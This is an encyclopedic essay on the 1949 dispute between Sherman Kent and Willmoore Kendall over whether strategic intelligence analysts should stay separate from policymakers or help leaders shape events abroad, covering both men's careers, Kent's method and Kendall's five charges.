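# The Kent–Kendall debate over what strategic intelligence is for

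## The two men, the texts and the dispute of 1949

The Kent–Kendall debate is about the purpose of strategic intelligence, and specifically whether analysts should describe the world to the people who govern or help them change it. In 1949 Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who had managed wartime research for the United States government, published *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*. He argued for a separate unit of experts that would supply policymakers with knowledge of foreign countries, while pressing those policymakers to say what they needed to know. That July Willmoore Kendall, a political theorist also at Yale, argued in a review of the book that intelligence should help elected leaders influence events abroad.

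Jack Davis said in *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949* (1992) that Kent's book was probably the most influential ever written on American intelligence analysis. Davis, who had served under Kent at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), thought Kendall's review deserved more attention from analysts and scholars.

### Kent's vocabulary

Kent used *strategic intelligence* to mean knowledge about other states and foreign conditions that a government uses to make high-level policy. In *The Content of Intelligence*, an undated CIA training abridgement of his book, he excludes the hunt for spies and traitors, the intelligence that troops use in combat, and all knowledge of the domestic scene. Kendall made the last exclusion one of his main targets. The *producers* of intelligence are the analysts who write it, and the *consumers* are the policymakers who use it.

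*Guidance* is what policymakers tell analysts about the decisions they face and the knowledge they need. Kent saw it as a continuing conversation, not just a list of requests, and explained it with the example of a road contractor. A contractor cannot usefully say how hard it is to make a road until he knows which two points it will connect, how much traffic it will carry and how heavy the heaviest vehicle will be. He then inspects the ground and comes back with a price, which may be far too high, and he and the customer begin to bargain over fewer lanes or a longer route with gentler grades.

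A *National Intelligence Estimate* is a formal judgement on a foreign question, agreed by the US intelligence agencies. The estimates feature prominently in later arguments about Kent, but they did not exist when he and Kendall wrote. Harold Ford (1980) recounts in a tribute to Kent that General Walter Bedell Smith, as director of central intelligence, introduced them in the autumn of 1950, after American intelligence had done badly at foreseeing North Korea's invasion of the South and then China's massive entry into the war.

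### Two careers

The United States entered the Second World War with little intelligence of any kind. In *The Need for an Intelligence Literature* (1955), Kent recalled that the government's resources had been "trifling" in 1941 and that some important American studies were little more than transcripts of British reports. He put much of the blame for the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 on the lack of an unpleasant, insistent employee who knew that Japan's hostility was growing and would have kept asking when, where and how the attack was coming.

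Kent had joined the Research and Analysis Branch, a body of scholars inside what became the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the wartime intelligence agency, shortly before the attack. He came from a political family in California, had spent some twenty years at Yale as a student and teacher, and studied nineteenth-century French politics. In 1942 his unit worked round the clock to produce studies of North African ports and railways before the Allied landings. Davis writes in a biographical essay, *Sherman Kent and the Profession of Intelligence Analysis* (2002), that the military customers could hardly believe so much useful information existed. Kent also remembered gaps in the information. A transport officer who had to move fighter aircraft from the docks of Algiers to a nearby airfield took their wings off because he was not sure how wide the streets were, although at least one route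 was amply wide.

When the government abolished OSS in 1945, its 1,500-person research unit went to the State Department, where Kent became the unit's deputy director and then its acting director. State did not much want the unit, because its own diplomats regarded themselves as the leading authorities on foreign countries. The department scattered the analysts among its regional bureaus, where they worked directly for policymakers. Kent's two superiors quit in protest, and he resigned in mid-1946.

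Much of the book stems from that episode. Kent had watched policy offices absorb an analytical unit and had seen good people leave, so he argued for separation from experience. But this was a single case, in a department that had little respect for the analysts to begin with, so it is weak evidence about what happens when policymakers want analysts close by.

Kent returned to government in November 1950 as deputy to William Langer, the Harvard historian who had led the wartime research branch and now headed the CIA's new Office of National Estimates. Kent succeeded him in January 1952 and stayed until the end of 1967. The CIA later named its school for analysts after Kent.

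Kendall reached Yale by a less orderly route. He grew up in Oklahoma and at four was reading material written for adults aloud to his father, a blind Methodist preacher. He attended five universities, including Oxford on a Rhodes scholarship. He completed the coursework for a doctorate in Romance languages but took his degree in political philosophy. His politics moved from the far left in the 1930s to staunch anti-communist conservatism in the 1940s.

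Kendall kept his belief in popular rule when he changed sides. Law & Liberty's *The Willmoore Kendall Story* (2021), a review of Christopher Owen's biography, traces this belief from Kendall's first book, a 1941 study in which he argued that majority rule was John Locke's fundamental principle, to his later defence of the people's right to govern themselves and resist the claims of experts. Kendall was therefore unlikely to welcome a plan for a permanent corps of expert advisers serving other officials.

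Most of Kendall's wartime posts seem to have been operational. From 1942 he served in Washington and Bogotá with a government office that conducted propaganda and psychological warfare in Latin America. Davis estimated that he had about a year's experience of analysis. He spent some months of 1946 as chief of Latin American research in the State Department's intelligence office, where he and Kent probably overlapped, and then ran the Latin American branch at the Central Intelligence Group, the CIA's immediate forerunner. Two colleagues there remembered him as contemptuous of his fellow branch chiefs and an obstacle to getting work done. By the autumn of 1947 he was teaching at Yale, which eventually paid him to give up his tenure.

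The two men's careers may partly explain the dispute. Kent had managed scholars and defended scholarship, while Kendall had been a propagandist and wanted to influence foreign events. But Kendall's objections concern method and democratic government, and their merit does not depend on how long he ran a branch or how badly he got on with the other branch chiefs.

### A book and a review

Kent drafted the book in 1947 with a Guggenheim Foundation grant and an office at the National War College, where he had been teaching. He finished the third and last draft late that year, within months of the law that created the CIA. Publishers were hesitant to take a book on analysis rather than espionage, and Princeton University Press did not publish it until 1949. The dispute with Kendall mainly concerns the final chapter, which covers the relations between intelligence producers and consumers in about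 twenty-seven pages.

The book kept selling. Ford lists reprints in the 1950s and 1960s and editions in Chinese, Japanese, Spanish, Portuguese and Korean, as well as pirated editions. Kent hardly changed the text. He adjusted two footnotes in 1951 and added a second preface in 1965.

Kendall's review, *The Function of Intelligence* (1949), appeared on pages 542 to 552 of the July issue of *World Politics*, then a new journal from an institute at Yale. Kent, Kendall and the journal were all in New Haven. Kendall begins by describing Kent's book as three books in one: a primer for a new recruit, a memorandum from an "Old Hand" to the colleagues who had stayed on in Washington, and Kent's attempt to make sense, partly for his own benefit, of an activity that had grown very fast. He did not think it perfectly satisfactory as any of the three, but he credited Kent with supplying the material for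 a serious public discussion of intelligence and policy in a democracy, and added that "it is high time for the public debate to commence."

### Was there a debate?

No debate began, at least not between Kent and Kendall themselves. Davis went through Kent's papers at Yale, interviewed people who had known one man or the other, and reported finding insufficient evidence to conclude that the two had debated.

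Kent and Kendall exchanged views from time to time in Washington and New Haven. In the preface to the 1949 edition, Kent thanked Kendall and three others for reading the manuscript and for "many kinds of advice." He also thanked about thirty more people, some of them as "disputants," so the acknowledgement does not single Kendall out as an opponent. The three drafts of the chapter on producers and consumers show no major changes. Kent never answered the review in print, but he kept a copy torn out of the journal, on which he mocked Kendall's reference to his experience as an intelligence "official."

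The drafts are the weakest evidence, because Kent finished the last of them a year and a half before the review appeared, and there is no record of what Kendall told him about the manuscript. The unchanged chapter is equally consistent with Kent hearing the objection and dismissing it, or with Kendall keeping it to himself until he had a journal to publish it in. The reprints are better evidence, because Kent returned to the book in 1951 and again in 1965, with the review in circulation, and left the chapter as it was.

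Kendall seems to have dropped the subject after his review. He kept working part-time for the government on psychological warfare but left almost no sign of interest in intelligence analysis. Charles Lichtenstein, his student and later his colleague, and Howard Penniman, who had worked with him since the late 1930s, could not recall Kendall ever mentioning his views on it. Most of what is known about the relationship therefore comes from Kent's side, and that evidence is also thin. Davis supposes that Kent probably thought Kendall's mixing of intelligence and policy "irresponsible," but the word came from Lichtenstein, who remembered using it in a conversation with Kent in the early 1950s.

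The debate over intelligence in Washington in those years, in congressional hearings and a series of official inquiries, was mostly about what kind of central agency to build and how it should deal with the departments' existing intelligence offices. Supporters of a strong agency also had a reason to keep quiet about its influence on policy, because critics were warning that it could threaten American democracy.

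These discussions touched on the subject of Kendall's review. The Eberstadt and Dulles reports, two of the official inquiries, recommended that intelligence units write reports to meet the requirements of policy officials rather than on the analysts' own initiative. That would have brought analysts closer to their consumers, but Kendall wanted them to go further and tell elected leaders which parts of a foreign situation the United States could change.

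The other reviewers of Kent's book did not take up his challenge either. William Jackson, a former OSS officer, wrote in the *New York Times* that it was "the best general book so far on any aspect of intelligence." Jackson had seen part of the draft in 1948, while serving with Allen Dulles on one of the inquiries, and later, as General Smith's deputy, he lobbied for Kent to run the estimates office. Langer, Kent's old chief, wrote in the *Yale Review* that the relationship of intelligence to policymaking was "still a burning issue in Washington" and deserved prolonged thought.

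Hans Morgenthau (1949), a theorist of international politics at the University of Chicago, reviewed the book for the American Political Science Association, and Richard Van Alstyne (1949), of the University of Southern California, gave it a single page in the *Annals* of the American Academy of Political and Social Science. Davis judges that the reviews other than Kendall's spent little or no time on relations with policymakers. Langer called the issue a burning one but did not take a side. On the evidence Davis assembled, only Kendall offered a rival account of what analysts are for.

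That left Kendall nearly alone. Davis considered whether he spoke for a faction and decided that he was a compulsive critic of conventional wisdom who stood almost outside the arguments of the day. Even the CIA officials who pushed for closer ties with policymakers in the 1960s apparently did so without direct knowledge of his views. The dispute owes its present name and much of its standing to Davis's article, which has the word "debate" in its title even though Davis found too little evidence for one.

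Some later writers have taken the title more literally than the text warrants. Zachery Tyson Brown (2020), in *What If Sherman Kent Was Wrong?*, describes an argument among many people that Kent and Kendall came to define, and he declares Kent the winner. Brown, a former intelligence officer who wants to reopen the question for present-day reasons, cites no exchange between the two that Davis had missed, and Davis is the safer guide to the history. Kent and Kendall did disagree in print, but without an exchange between them, Kendall's side rests on one eleven-page review, with no second statement from him to clarify its obscure points and no reply from Kent to test it against.

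## Kent's position: expert knowledge kept separate from policy

Kent wanted a government to have strategic intelligence so that its undertakings would not "fail from sheer ignorance," in the words of the CIA abridgement. Some of that knowledge supports a government's own initiatives. Before its leaders choose between a loan, a threat and a resolution at the United Nations, they should know how the other country will react, what it could do in return and where it is weak. Leaders need the rest for protection, to know what other states may be planning against them and how much force those states could use to carry it out.

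In Kent's view, analysts study a foreign country because their own government is about to act towards it, or because that country may be about to act against them, rather than for the sake of learning itself.

### One country, three kinds of knowledge

Kent sorted this knowledge into three kinds. *Basic description* covers what changes slowly, *current reporting* covers what is changing now, and *speculative-evaluative* knowledge consists of estimates of what another state can and will do. He invented a country, Great Frusina, mainly to explain how analysts make estimates, but it can also illustrate the other two kinds.

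A basic description of Great Frusina would fill an encyclopaedia, covering its terrain, population, government, ports, factories and steel capacity. The section on roads would log the surface, width, gradients and bridges of each main route, kilometre by kilometre, so that a transport officer could work out how fast the heaviest vehicle can travel and how many can pass before the road breaks up.

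Kent took many of his examples from wartime handbooks, but a peacetime one better shows how plain description can bear on policy. Under Secretary of State Clayton went before a congressional committee to defend a request for $350 million for international relief, some of it for China. Kent lists what Clayton should have known, beginning with how many Chinese were starving and whether this happened every year. If the famine was chronic, feeding China would become a permanent expense, and the United States might do better to pursue its aims there in some other way. That answer could damage Clayton's case even if nobody recommended anything to him.

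Current reporting keeps the encyclopaedia up to date. In Kent's example, the people watching Great Frusina learn that it is expanding its Christian missions in the Belgian Congo and has appointed Brother Nepomuk as aide to the new director. This could be trivial or very important. Kent wanted reporters to follow everything from military recruitment to elementary history textbooks, and to spot the people who would matter in ten years' time. He knew that no staff could watch it all, so he wanted them to watch whatever was relevant to present or approaching national problems. He admitted that this was "no answer" to the question of what to leave out.

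For the speculative-evaluative kind, analysts first work out Great Frusina's *strategic stature*, meaning the influence it can exert in a particular international situation. Kent thought calculating a country's power was meaningless until the analyst had specified the adversary, time, place and probable means. Analysts then weigh Great Frusina's non-military instruments, such as propaganda, trade and embargoes, and its *war potential*, which includes its existing forces and those it could mobilise.

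Mobilisation depends partly on what Kent called the fat, slack and flexibility of the economy. Fat is accumulated wealth, such as the foreign assets and large merchant fleet with which Britain entered the Second World War. The Italians, he says, had practically no fat. Slack is unused capacity, such as a forty-hour week or a small number of women in paid work. Flexibility is the ability to quickly turn a typewriter factory into a machine-gun factory.

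The analyst subtracts *specific vulnerabilities* from this total, the points where a small effort would have a large effect. Kent's example is a speech Secretary of State Byrnes gave at Stuttgart in September 1946. The Soviet Union had been assuring the Poles that their new western frontier was settled while telling Germans in its occupation zone that it was still open. Byrnes asked publicly which was true. The Russians had to reassure the Poles, and lost support in Germany.

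Lastly, the analyst looks at Great Frusina's past behavior and its view of its own strength, which may be wrong. The analyst then estimates its probable courses of action, including its reactions to American moves. Kent asks, for instance, how the Soviet Union would respond if the United States secured naval and air facilities at Malta, Cyprus and three other places around the Mediterranean.

The Byrnes and Mediterranean examples suggest that Kent wanted more than an inventory of foreign facts. He expected analysts to find weaknesses their government could exploit and to estimate the effects of actions it might take. Kendall thought Kent's plan did not give analysts enough knowledge of their own side to do this well.

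### Research in seven stages

Kent held that all this knowledge comes from research, which he divided into seven stages. Great Frusina's missionaries show how the early ones work.

In the first stage, a problem appears. A policymaker may raise it, an employee whose only job is to ask hard questions may think of it, or someone watching events abroad may notice something odd, as with Brother Nepomuk. In the second stage, the analysts decide which aspect of the problem matters to the United States. They could investigate church and state in Great Frusina, its relations with Belgium, or missionary work in general, and would probably learn something interesting from each. But one of them knows that the Congo has large uranium deposits, and discovers that Brother Nepomuk won a Nobel Prize for work in geology. He now suspects that Great Frusina is after the uranium. At this point, Kent says, he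 must ask the people he serves which lines of inquiry would help them and what they would do if he were right.

Guidance from policymakers comes before most of the evidence. Kent thought a lack of guidance did some of its worst damage at this stage, because analysts cannot properly formulate the question without knowing what action their government is considering.

The third stage is the collection of data and the fourth is their evaluation, which Kent would have preferred to call criticism. A good critic who has unquestionable evidence that Great Frusina's steel capacity is 36 million tons throws out a report that puts it at 45 million. Kent distrusted attempts to replace this knowledge with a code. During the war one office circulated a document about American neglect of the inhabitants of Oran, in Algeria, and graded it A-3, meaning a good source but unreliable content. A recipient investigated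 and found that it was an off-the-record speech by an important French official. The grade had hidden the fact that a supposed friend had attacked the Americans so violently, which was far more important than whether he was right about Oran.

In the fifth stage the analysts look for meaning in the evidence and form hypotheses, preferably many. Kent admitted that hypotheses already start to appear with the first piece of data. In the sixth stage the analysts collect more evidence to confirm or refute the promising hypotheses, and in the seventh they present the surviving one as the best available approximation to the truth.

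Kent worried about that last step because consumers wanted short papers and disliked footnotes. He tells a story about a country that had described the airfields in one of its colonies to another government. Some were ready, some were about to be built, and some were waiting for land. The first report distinguished these groups and cited its source. Then an office in a third country dropped both the citation and the warning about land, a second office copied the list onto cards that had no box for unfinished fields, and a third office made maps from the cards. The sites were to be one mile square, so the mapmakers assumed the runways would follow the diagonal. They marked runways of 7,000 to 8,000 feet at about forty-eight airfields that nobody ever completed.

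### Why scholarship should carry over

Kent had worked out most of this method before he knew anything about intelligence. *Writing History*, his 1941 guide for undergraduates, compares historical research with Francis Bacon's scientific method. The researcher gathers facts, forms hypotheses from them, and tests the hypotheses for signs of his own ignorance or bias. *Beacon and Warning*, a prize essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, traces Kent's approach to analysis back to that book. Davis (2002) describes the same training in *Sherman Kent and the Profession of Intelligence Analysis*, where a historian had to test whether his sources were authentic and then curb his own "predilections and prejudices" in favour of convenient answers.

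An analyst can check a claim about a present-day foreign army against independent evidence, much as a historian checks a claim about a nineteenth-century ministry. Kent had seen this idea tried during the war, when his colleagues used ordinary libraries to meet many military needs for information.

In defending forecasting, Kent conceded that the social sciences were less precise than the natural sciences and might always be. But he believed that they had advanced enormously in fifty years, and that their progress in forecasting was even more important than their progress in description. He said that an estimate might not be exactly right, but that he preferred it to a crystal ball, which he saw as the only alternative. The usual alternative, however, is the judgement of a diplomat or a minister who may also know the country well, and Kent gives no reason to think that analysts would regularly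 do better.

*Beacon and Warning* calls Kent's faith in a science of prediction hubris and judges the record of his estimates office "decidedly mixed." The office's most famous error was over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Kent allows for error in one place, but in another he expects well-equipped analysts to make shrewd guesses about what any country would do "in any circumstance whatsoever." The criticism weakens that expectation much more than it weakens the case for testing sources and considering rival hypotheses, which would be worth doing even if nobody could forecast anything.

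Kent's own account of working conditions raises another difficulty. Scholars can correct one another's errors because they can see the evidence, but intelligence services hide evidence even from their own staff. Kent wondered how far Keynes would have got if libraries had withheld large blocks of economic data from him as secret. He wanted secrecy to interfere only as far as was absolutely necessary, but some secrecy will always be necessary. An intelligence service can therefore use scholarly methods, but its work will never be as open to criticism as a scholar's.

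Kent's method also needs unusual people. In 1946 he sent the head of the Central Intelligence Group a list of about two dozen professors to recruit. He thought an intelligence organisation should resemble a large university faculty, with a kind of academic freedom and "tolerance for the queer bird and the eccentric with a unique talent." According to Davis, when the anti-communist investigations of the early 1950s threatened to impose conformity on the government, Kent said that a staff screened too finely would be "as alike as tiles on a bathroom floor." A policy office with a deadline was unlikely to allow such freedom.

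### The argument about distance

Kent's case for a separate unit can be set out as follows:

1. Intelligence is useful only if it bears on a decision, so analysts need guidance from the people who will decide.
2. Analysts who work for a policy office tend to absorb its "slant" or "line."
3. Good administration can cure the other harms of absorbing analysts into a policy office, but it cannot cure this one.
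4. Therefore the government should keep analysts in a separate unit and work constantly at contact between them and policymakers.

The need for guidance follows from Kent's four requirements for intelligence, which Davis quotes from the book: it must be complete, accurate, delivered on time and "capable of serving as a basis for action." An analyst could perhaps be accurate without guidance, but he cannot know what would count as complete, when a paper is due or what action it should serve unless somebody tells him.

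Kent described what happens when policymakers don't tell analysts what they are planning or what they need to know. Policymakers decide to revise their China policy without telling the analysts, discover weeks later that they need a population estimate, and ask for a month's work overnight. Another consumer asks for everything there is to know about Java because he fears that naming the one small fact he needs would reveal a secret plan, and the analyst may leave that fact out. Analysts treated this way stop caring and become what the CIA abridgement calls "dumb and unhappy automatons."

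Kent agreed that analysts would get all the guidance they could want if they moved into the policy office, but he thought policymakers would treat them as spare staff and draw the ablest into operations. Policymakers would fill the others' days with small factual questions, leaving no long stretches for research. Analysts scattered among several offices would also no longer have to reconcile their views with one another or measure their work against a common standard. Kent thought administrative remedies might deal with the worst of these problems.

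Kent saw no such remedy for slant. People who have to get something done, he argued, soon settle on the course they like best, often before they have many of the relevant facts. Their preference becomes a "view," then a "position," and they find a "line" to support it. With time and some opposition, it hardens into something like policy. As Davis points out, Kent meant the settled opinion of any office, not only the official policy of the United States. An analyst whose boss holds such an opinion will find it hard to write against it, and will sometimes become its open apologist.

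Kent conceded that independent analysts also had this fault. He said intelligence staffs were full of battles over Tito and his rival Mihailovich in Yugoslavia, aid to China, and a Jewish national home in Palestine, though the people on each side had seen substantially the same evidence. He used these failings to strengthen his case, arguing that if trained scholars take sides even under the best conditions, they will do so more often when the people they work for already have a side.

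Kent supported keeping expert knowledge separate from policy with a passage from *Public Opinion* (1922), by the journalist Walter Lippmann, who wanted those who investigate and those who execute to answer to different heads, be recruited differently and, if possible, be paid from separate funds. Lippmann wanted the separation to be as absolute as possible. Kent's conclusion was milder, because he also saw a duty to keep trying "every known device" to make the two sides familiar with each other.

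### Too far was worse than too close

Readers often remember that Kent wanted intelligence kept separate from policy but forget that he also saw a danger in too much distance. Davis reports that Kent conceded in the book that being too far from policy was a greater danger than being too close. The CIA abridgement reverses this ranking and calls distance the "lesser danger." Davis is more reliable here because he worked from the book, which the abridgement condenses. Immediately afterwards, the abridgement also describes the danger of closeness as "not to be readily dismissed," which would be odd if Kent had just ranked it as the greater danger.

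In a 1948 letter to Admiral Hillenkoetter, the director of the CIA, Kent worried about the isolation of the agency's Office of Reports and Estimates, which already had the separation he recommended. *Synthesizing with Clients*, an article on relations between analysts and policymakers, quotes his warning that the office had no policy consumer within its own organisation and would probably suffer from a lack of "close, confidential, and friendly guidance." He urged Hillenkoetter to bring it into the closest and most direct contact with its consumers.

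Some military commanders imposed a much stricter form of detachment by keeping their intelligence officers ignorant of their own side's forces and plans. They reasoned that an officer who expected to win would underrate the enemy and one who expected to lose would overrate him. Kent saw the point but listed the practice among the obstacles to good relations. He said an officer without this information would feel that he risked producing useless work however hard he tried.

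Davis notes that Kent also called intelligence "useless" when policymakers ignored it, whatever their reason. This is hard to reconcile with the picture of Kent as a scholar content to be right. He accepted that policymakers were free to reject advice, and that someone less close to the subject might see what the specialist had missed. But he feared a ruler who rejected advice habitually. Hitler's early hunches had been brilliant, and he apparently never asked why, so he kept overruling his advisers until the hunches failed. Kent thought this ruined the advisers too. He said "there ceases to be intelligence" once analysts realise that there is no sense in sending up anything their leader does not already believe.

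### What analysts could say about policy

Kent gave analysts what he called a service function. They were not to set objectives, draft policy, make plans or carry out operations. In a passage that Davis quotes from Kent's book, their job was to stand behind the people who act "with the book open at the right page." They should point out any stubborn fact that policymakers might be neglecting and, if asked, examine alternative courses of action "without indicating choice."

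The last of these duties takes analysts well into policymaking. In the CIA abridgement, Kent describes their part as studying the situation exhaustively and then impartially exploring all the alternative solutions. He knew that analysts could abuse this role. He recalled that British intelligence could readily prove that Europe had a "soft underbelly" and that every other way into Hitler's fortress was impregnable. But he thought it was riskier for policymakers to exclude analysts than to listen to them, at least if the analysts were able and honest.

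Comparing courses of action without indicating a choice is harder than Kent suggests. Suppose an analyst reports that one option will probably fail, a second will probably succeed but with serious drawbacks, and a third will succeed with few. He has not recommended anything, but everyone can tell which option looks best. Kent's restriction still has some use because it leaves the final judgment to the policymaker, who may care about things the analyst has not weighed, such as the reaction of Congress or a promise to an ally. But it cannot keep analysis from influencing the decision, and Kent is unlikely to have wanted that, since he wanted analysis to be useful.

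### Does the argument require a separate unit?

Kent gives a good reason not to let policymakers control analysts' careers, but it is less clear that he gives a reason for a separate organisation. A government could leave analysts in the policy office, have somebody else decide their pay, promotion and assignments, and guarantee their right to circulate a dissent. Kent says that slant would elude "the most ingenious administrative devices," but he does not show why any particular device would fail, and his time at the State Department had not tested one.

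Kent gives two accounts of how slant spreads, and they call for different remedies. In the first, analysts defer to the people who control their work. Removing that control would largely solve the problem, and analysts could then safely spend every day with policymakers. In the second, a group intent on getting something done persuades itself, and analysts who share its work come to share its enthusiasm. Paying analysts separately would not help much against that, and the constant contact Kent recommends might bring the slant back.

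Giving analysts a different boss and office from policymakers removes one motive for slanting analysis, but not the desire to be heard. Kent's remark about Hitler's advisers implies that analysts will trim what they say to get a hearing at all. An independent unit that badly wants its papers read could do the same to please a president it rarely meets.

Kent's argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one he draws. It shows that a policy office is likely to be a bad employer of analysts, and that someone else should probably employ them. A separate unit is one way to do this, and it would also provide common standards and help protect against other offices taking its staff. But Kent himself thought good administration could achieve much of that without a separate unit.

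Kent thought distance from policymakers was a greater danger than absorption into their work, so his case for separation makes sense only if he also thought distance was easier to repair. A separate intelligence unit can arrange meetings and exchange staff with policymakers, while an absorbed one cannot recover its objectivity. This view is reasonable, but Kent's own chapter gives grounds for doubting it. He says that policymakers resent being given an "external brain," that they distrust people who will not share the risk if things go wrong, and that both sides keep secrets from each other. He expected relations at the top to remain poor in peacetime. If so, his plan guarantees protection against slant but does not ensure that intelligence gets the guidance it needs from policymakers.

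Kent summed this up in a maxim that Davis calls well known: intelligence must be close enough to policy to have the greatest amount of guidance, but not so close that it loses its objectivity and integrity of judgement. Nobody could apply the maxim as it stands, because it gives no way to tell whether intelligence is too close to policy or too far from it, and after any failure a critic can blame whichever they prefer.

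The maxim is more useful if one separates two meanings of *close*, contact and control. Guidance depends on contact, which means that analysts know which decisions are coming and can ask what a request is for. The threat to objectivity that Kent describes comes mainly from control, which means that policymakers can reward, reassign or overrule the analysts. An organisation can have a lot of contact and very little control, which is roughly what Kent's bargain prescribes. It can also check for problems with either. A request for everything about Java is a sign of too little contact, and an analyst who needs his consumer's approval for promotion is under too much control.

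This reading still assumes that contact by itself does little harm. Kent seems mostly to have believed that in 1949, but he was much less sure after some years of running an estimates office.

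## Kendall's position: analysis that helps leaders shape events

Kendall agreed with much of Kent's account of what was wrong with American intelligence. He accepted that analysts need guidance from policymakers and that they were not getting it on major foreign policy decisions. Davis thinks Kendall was at least as alarmed as Kent by the failures since the war. But Kendall thought Kent's remedy was too small. He complained, in a line that Brown quotes, that Kent's was "not the book of a reformer," and he wanted to see the arrangements Kent would set up "if all the resistances were removed." He thought that even if the government adopted all of Kent's proposals, the improvement would be "very small."

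Kendall wanted analysts to identify the parts of a problem that American action could influence. He reasoned that a president reads about France because the United States might do something about France. Even an accurate description of events there leaves out how American action could change them, which is what the president most needs to know. CIA managers partly revived Kendall's approach in the 1980s.

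This was also Kendall's answer to the problem of getting guidance from policymakers. Kent wanted analysts to keep asking policymakers what they needed. Kendall, on Davis's reading, doubted that policymakers would ever say unless analysts first offered them more. He was probably right. A senator who receives a description of French politics can thank the analyst and do nothing else. If he reads that American aid would make a change of government less likely, he has to decide whether he wants that, and the analyst will learn more from his reaction than from another request for guidance.

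Kendall made five charges against Kent, and some are much stronger than others.

### The wartime picture

Kendall thought Kent had an "essentially wartime conception" of the analyst's job. He said that concentrating on present and possible enemies drew attention away from "the big job," which he described as "the carving out of United States destiny in the world as a whole."

In wartime, the government has already chosen its aim and its enemy, so an analyst can study the enemy without asking what his government wants. In 1949 the United States was still deciding how far to commit itself to rebuilding and defending western Europe. Most of the countries involved were friendly, and a lot depended on American decisions. An analyst who kept his wartime habits would know most about the countries where the United States had the least influence.

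Kent's book partly supports the charge. His study of Great Frusina leads to an assessment of its war potential. But some of his other examples come from peacetime, and Clayton's request for relief money concerned famine rather than armies.

Kent could also have said that the atomic bomb made the distinction between war and peace less useful to an intelligence service. Ford quotes a 1946 article in which Kent wrote that other countries would certainly learn the technical secrets of atomic energy, and that this made intelligence "one of the most vital elements in our survival." A government that could lose a city on the first day of a war has to watch its enemies before the war starts. Kendall's complaint about emphasis was fair, but Kent did have a peacetime role for intelligence in mind.

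### Documents and theory

Kendall's second charge was that Kent had a "crassly empirical conception of the research process," a fault he associated with historians. He wanted to rescue analysts from the "tidal wave of documents" that Kent would have them process. He would hire many of them for their training in theory, as economists and sociologists used the word, and give them working conditions "calculated to encourage thought." For current news, they would telephone the field instead of waiting for outdated reports.

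Kendall was also unimpressed by secret sources. In a footnote to *The Function of Intelligence*, he asks the reader to imagine running an intelligence agency in France and wanting to know what goes on in the United States. The reader must choose whether to start with an airmail subscription to the *New York Times* or with sending four former French intelligence officers to hand out money in Washington. Kendall assumed the reader would choose the newspaper, and then asked how sure he was that he would send the four men at all. Kent had little reason to disagree, since his wartime colleagues had found much of what they needed in ordinary libraries.

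Kendall's kind of analysis needs theory, which makes his charge about theory more than a political scientist's jibe at a historian. Suppose the documents show that French governments tend to fall when the price of bread rises. That would not prove that cheaper bread would keep the next government in office, because a bad harvest might have caused both the high prices and the unrest. To predict the effect of outside action, an analyst needs a theory of what causes what. Kendall does not make this connection in the passages Davis quotes, but it is the best reason to take his charge seriously.

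Kent could point to his stage of forming hypotheses as proof that he never supposed documents could be understood without interpretation. He might also have distrusted reports by telephone, since someone still has to check whether a caller in Paris has described this morning's crisis correctly. The forty-eight airfields that nobody finished got onto maps because people passed a report along without its warnings.

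The CIA's work over the next few years partly tests Kendall's charge. *The Intelligence Intellectuals* (Ard, 2026) reviews a history of the same name by Peter Grace, a lecturer at the University of Otago in New Zealand. Grace describes how General Smith brought in Langer, Kent and Max Millikan, an economist from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, when social science had enormous prestige. Millikan helped design ways of estimating the size of the Soviet economy. One group of analysts drafted each National Intelligence Estimate, and a senior board reviewed it and often changed the conclusion. A panel of outside consultants also reviewed the estimates. Grace concludes that this rigour won over the agency's detractors.

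The agency was therefore hiring from at least one of the fields Kendall had named. Yet Grace says that the "deployment of scientific theories" there "would remain elusive." He asks how analysts could use such methods on short deadlines, and he describes careful conclusions giving way to the demand "Just give me an answer!" Nor could analysts determine what an adversary intended from figures on material conditions. Reliable data and academic experts on the Soviet Union were scarce, so Millikan's office had to train its own experts and work out total defence spending from the bottom up.

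The social science that reached the CIA seems to have consisted mostly of measurement and review. Ard, a retired CIA officer, places it in an academic movement that favoured quantitative methods and empirical data and left out norms and values. An agency could fully adopt this approach and still be too empirical for Kendall.

Grace's findings therefore support Kendall's account of the problem more than his solution. If deadlines and missing data kept theory out of an agency that had hired distinguished professors, a few more theorists would probably have met the same obstacles. In the passages Davis quotes, Kendall names no theory that could improve an estimate. Economics was the most likely source of one, but economists disagreed about the Soviet Union. Warren Nutter, who worked with the bottom-up method, disputed that the Soviet economy was a powerhouse, while some of his colleagues continued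 to admire it.

### A tape already printed

Kendall accused Kent, and the people then running American intelligence, of a "compulsive preoccupation with prediction" and with removing surprise from foreign affairs. His example was the violence that broke out in Bogotá, Colombia, in April 1948, while Secretary of State George Marshall was there for a conference. The CIA's failure to warn of it became known as the "South American Pearl Harbor." Kendall thought it absurd for intelligence officers to look "shamefaced" because they had not told Marshall the day and hour. The rioting followed the murder of a popular politician, and no amount of research on Colombia would have predicted when that murder would happen.

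Kendall thought the demand for dates rested on a mistaken idea of history. Kent and his colleagues, he said, thought of the course of events as "a tape all printed up inside a machine," which intelligence officers read out to the planners. Someone who thinks of events this way has no reason to ask what his own government could do to change them. Kendall wanted leaders to see events as something they could try to influence, and he wanted analysts to show them where they could do so.

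Kendall explained the difference between absolute and contingent predictions in a footnote. An *absolute prediction* is a claim that an event will happen, made without reference to what anyone might do about it. His examples are that General de Gaulle "will come to power this day six months" and that Japan will attack Pearl Harbor on a particular day and hour. A *contingent prediction* describes the factors that will determine an outcome, such as whether and when de Gaulle comes to power, and how those factors can be influenced "by action from the outside."

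Kendall did not name the factors. De Gaulle was out of office in 1949 and led an opposition movement, so an analyst might have started with the survival of the governing coalition, rising prices and the threat of Communist strikes. American aid could help curb prices. Open American support for the coalition might strengthen it, or might let de Gaulle say that foreigners were running France. Washington could perhaps do very little about the strikes. A president who read this analysis would learn which factors he could influence and which he could not, though not when de Gaulle might take power or how likely that was.

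In his footnote, Kendall calls a forecast *contingent* when someone can influence the outcome. Brown takes the word to mean that the outcome depends on several interacting variables. Tomorrow's weather depends on many such variables, but nobody can change it, so a forecast of rain is not contingent in Kendall's sense. A forecast about a coup that depends only on one general's loyalty could be, if another government is able to bribe him. The two readings lead to different criticisms of Kent. On Brown's reading, Kent's method fails when the world gets complicated, and a better model of the foreign country might fix it. Kendall's complaint is that analysts do not consider what their own side can do, which they cannot learn from a model of the foreign country alone.

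The image of the tape overstates Kent's fault, since his Stuttgart and Mediterranean examples both concern the effects of American action.

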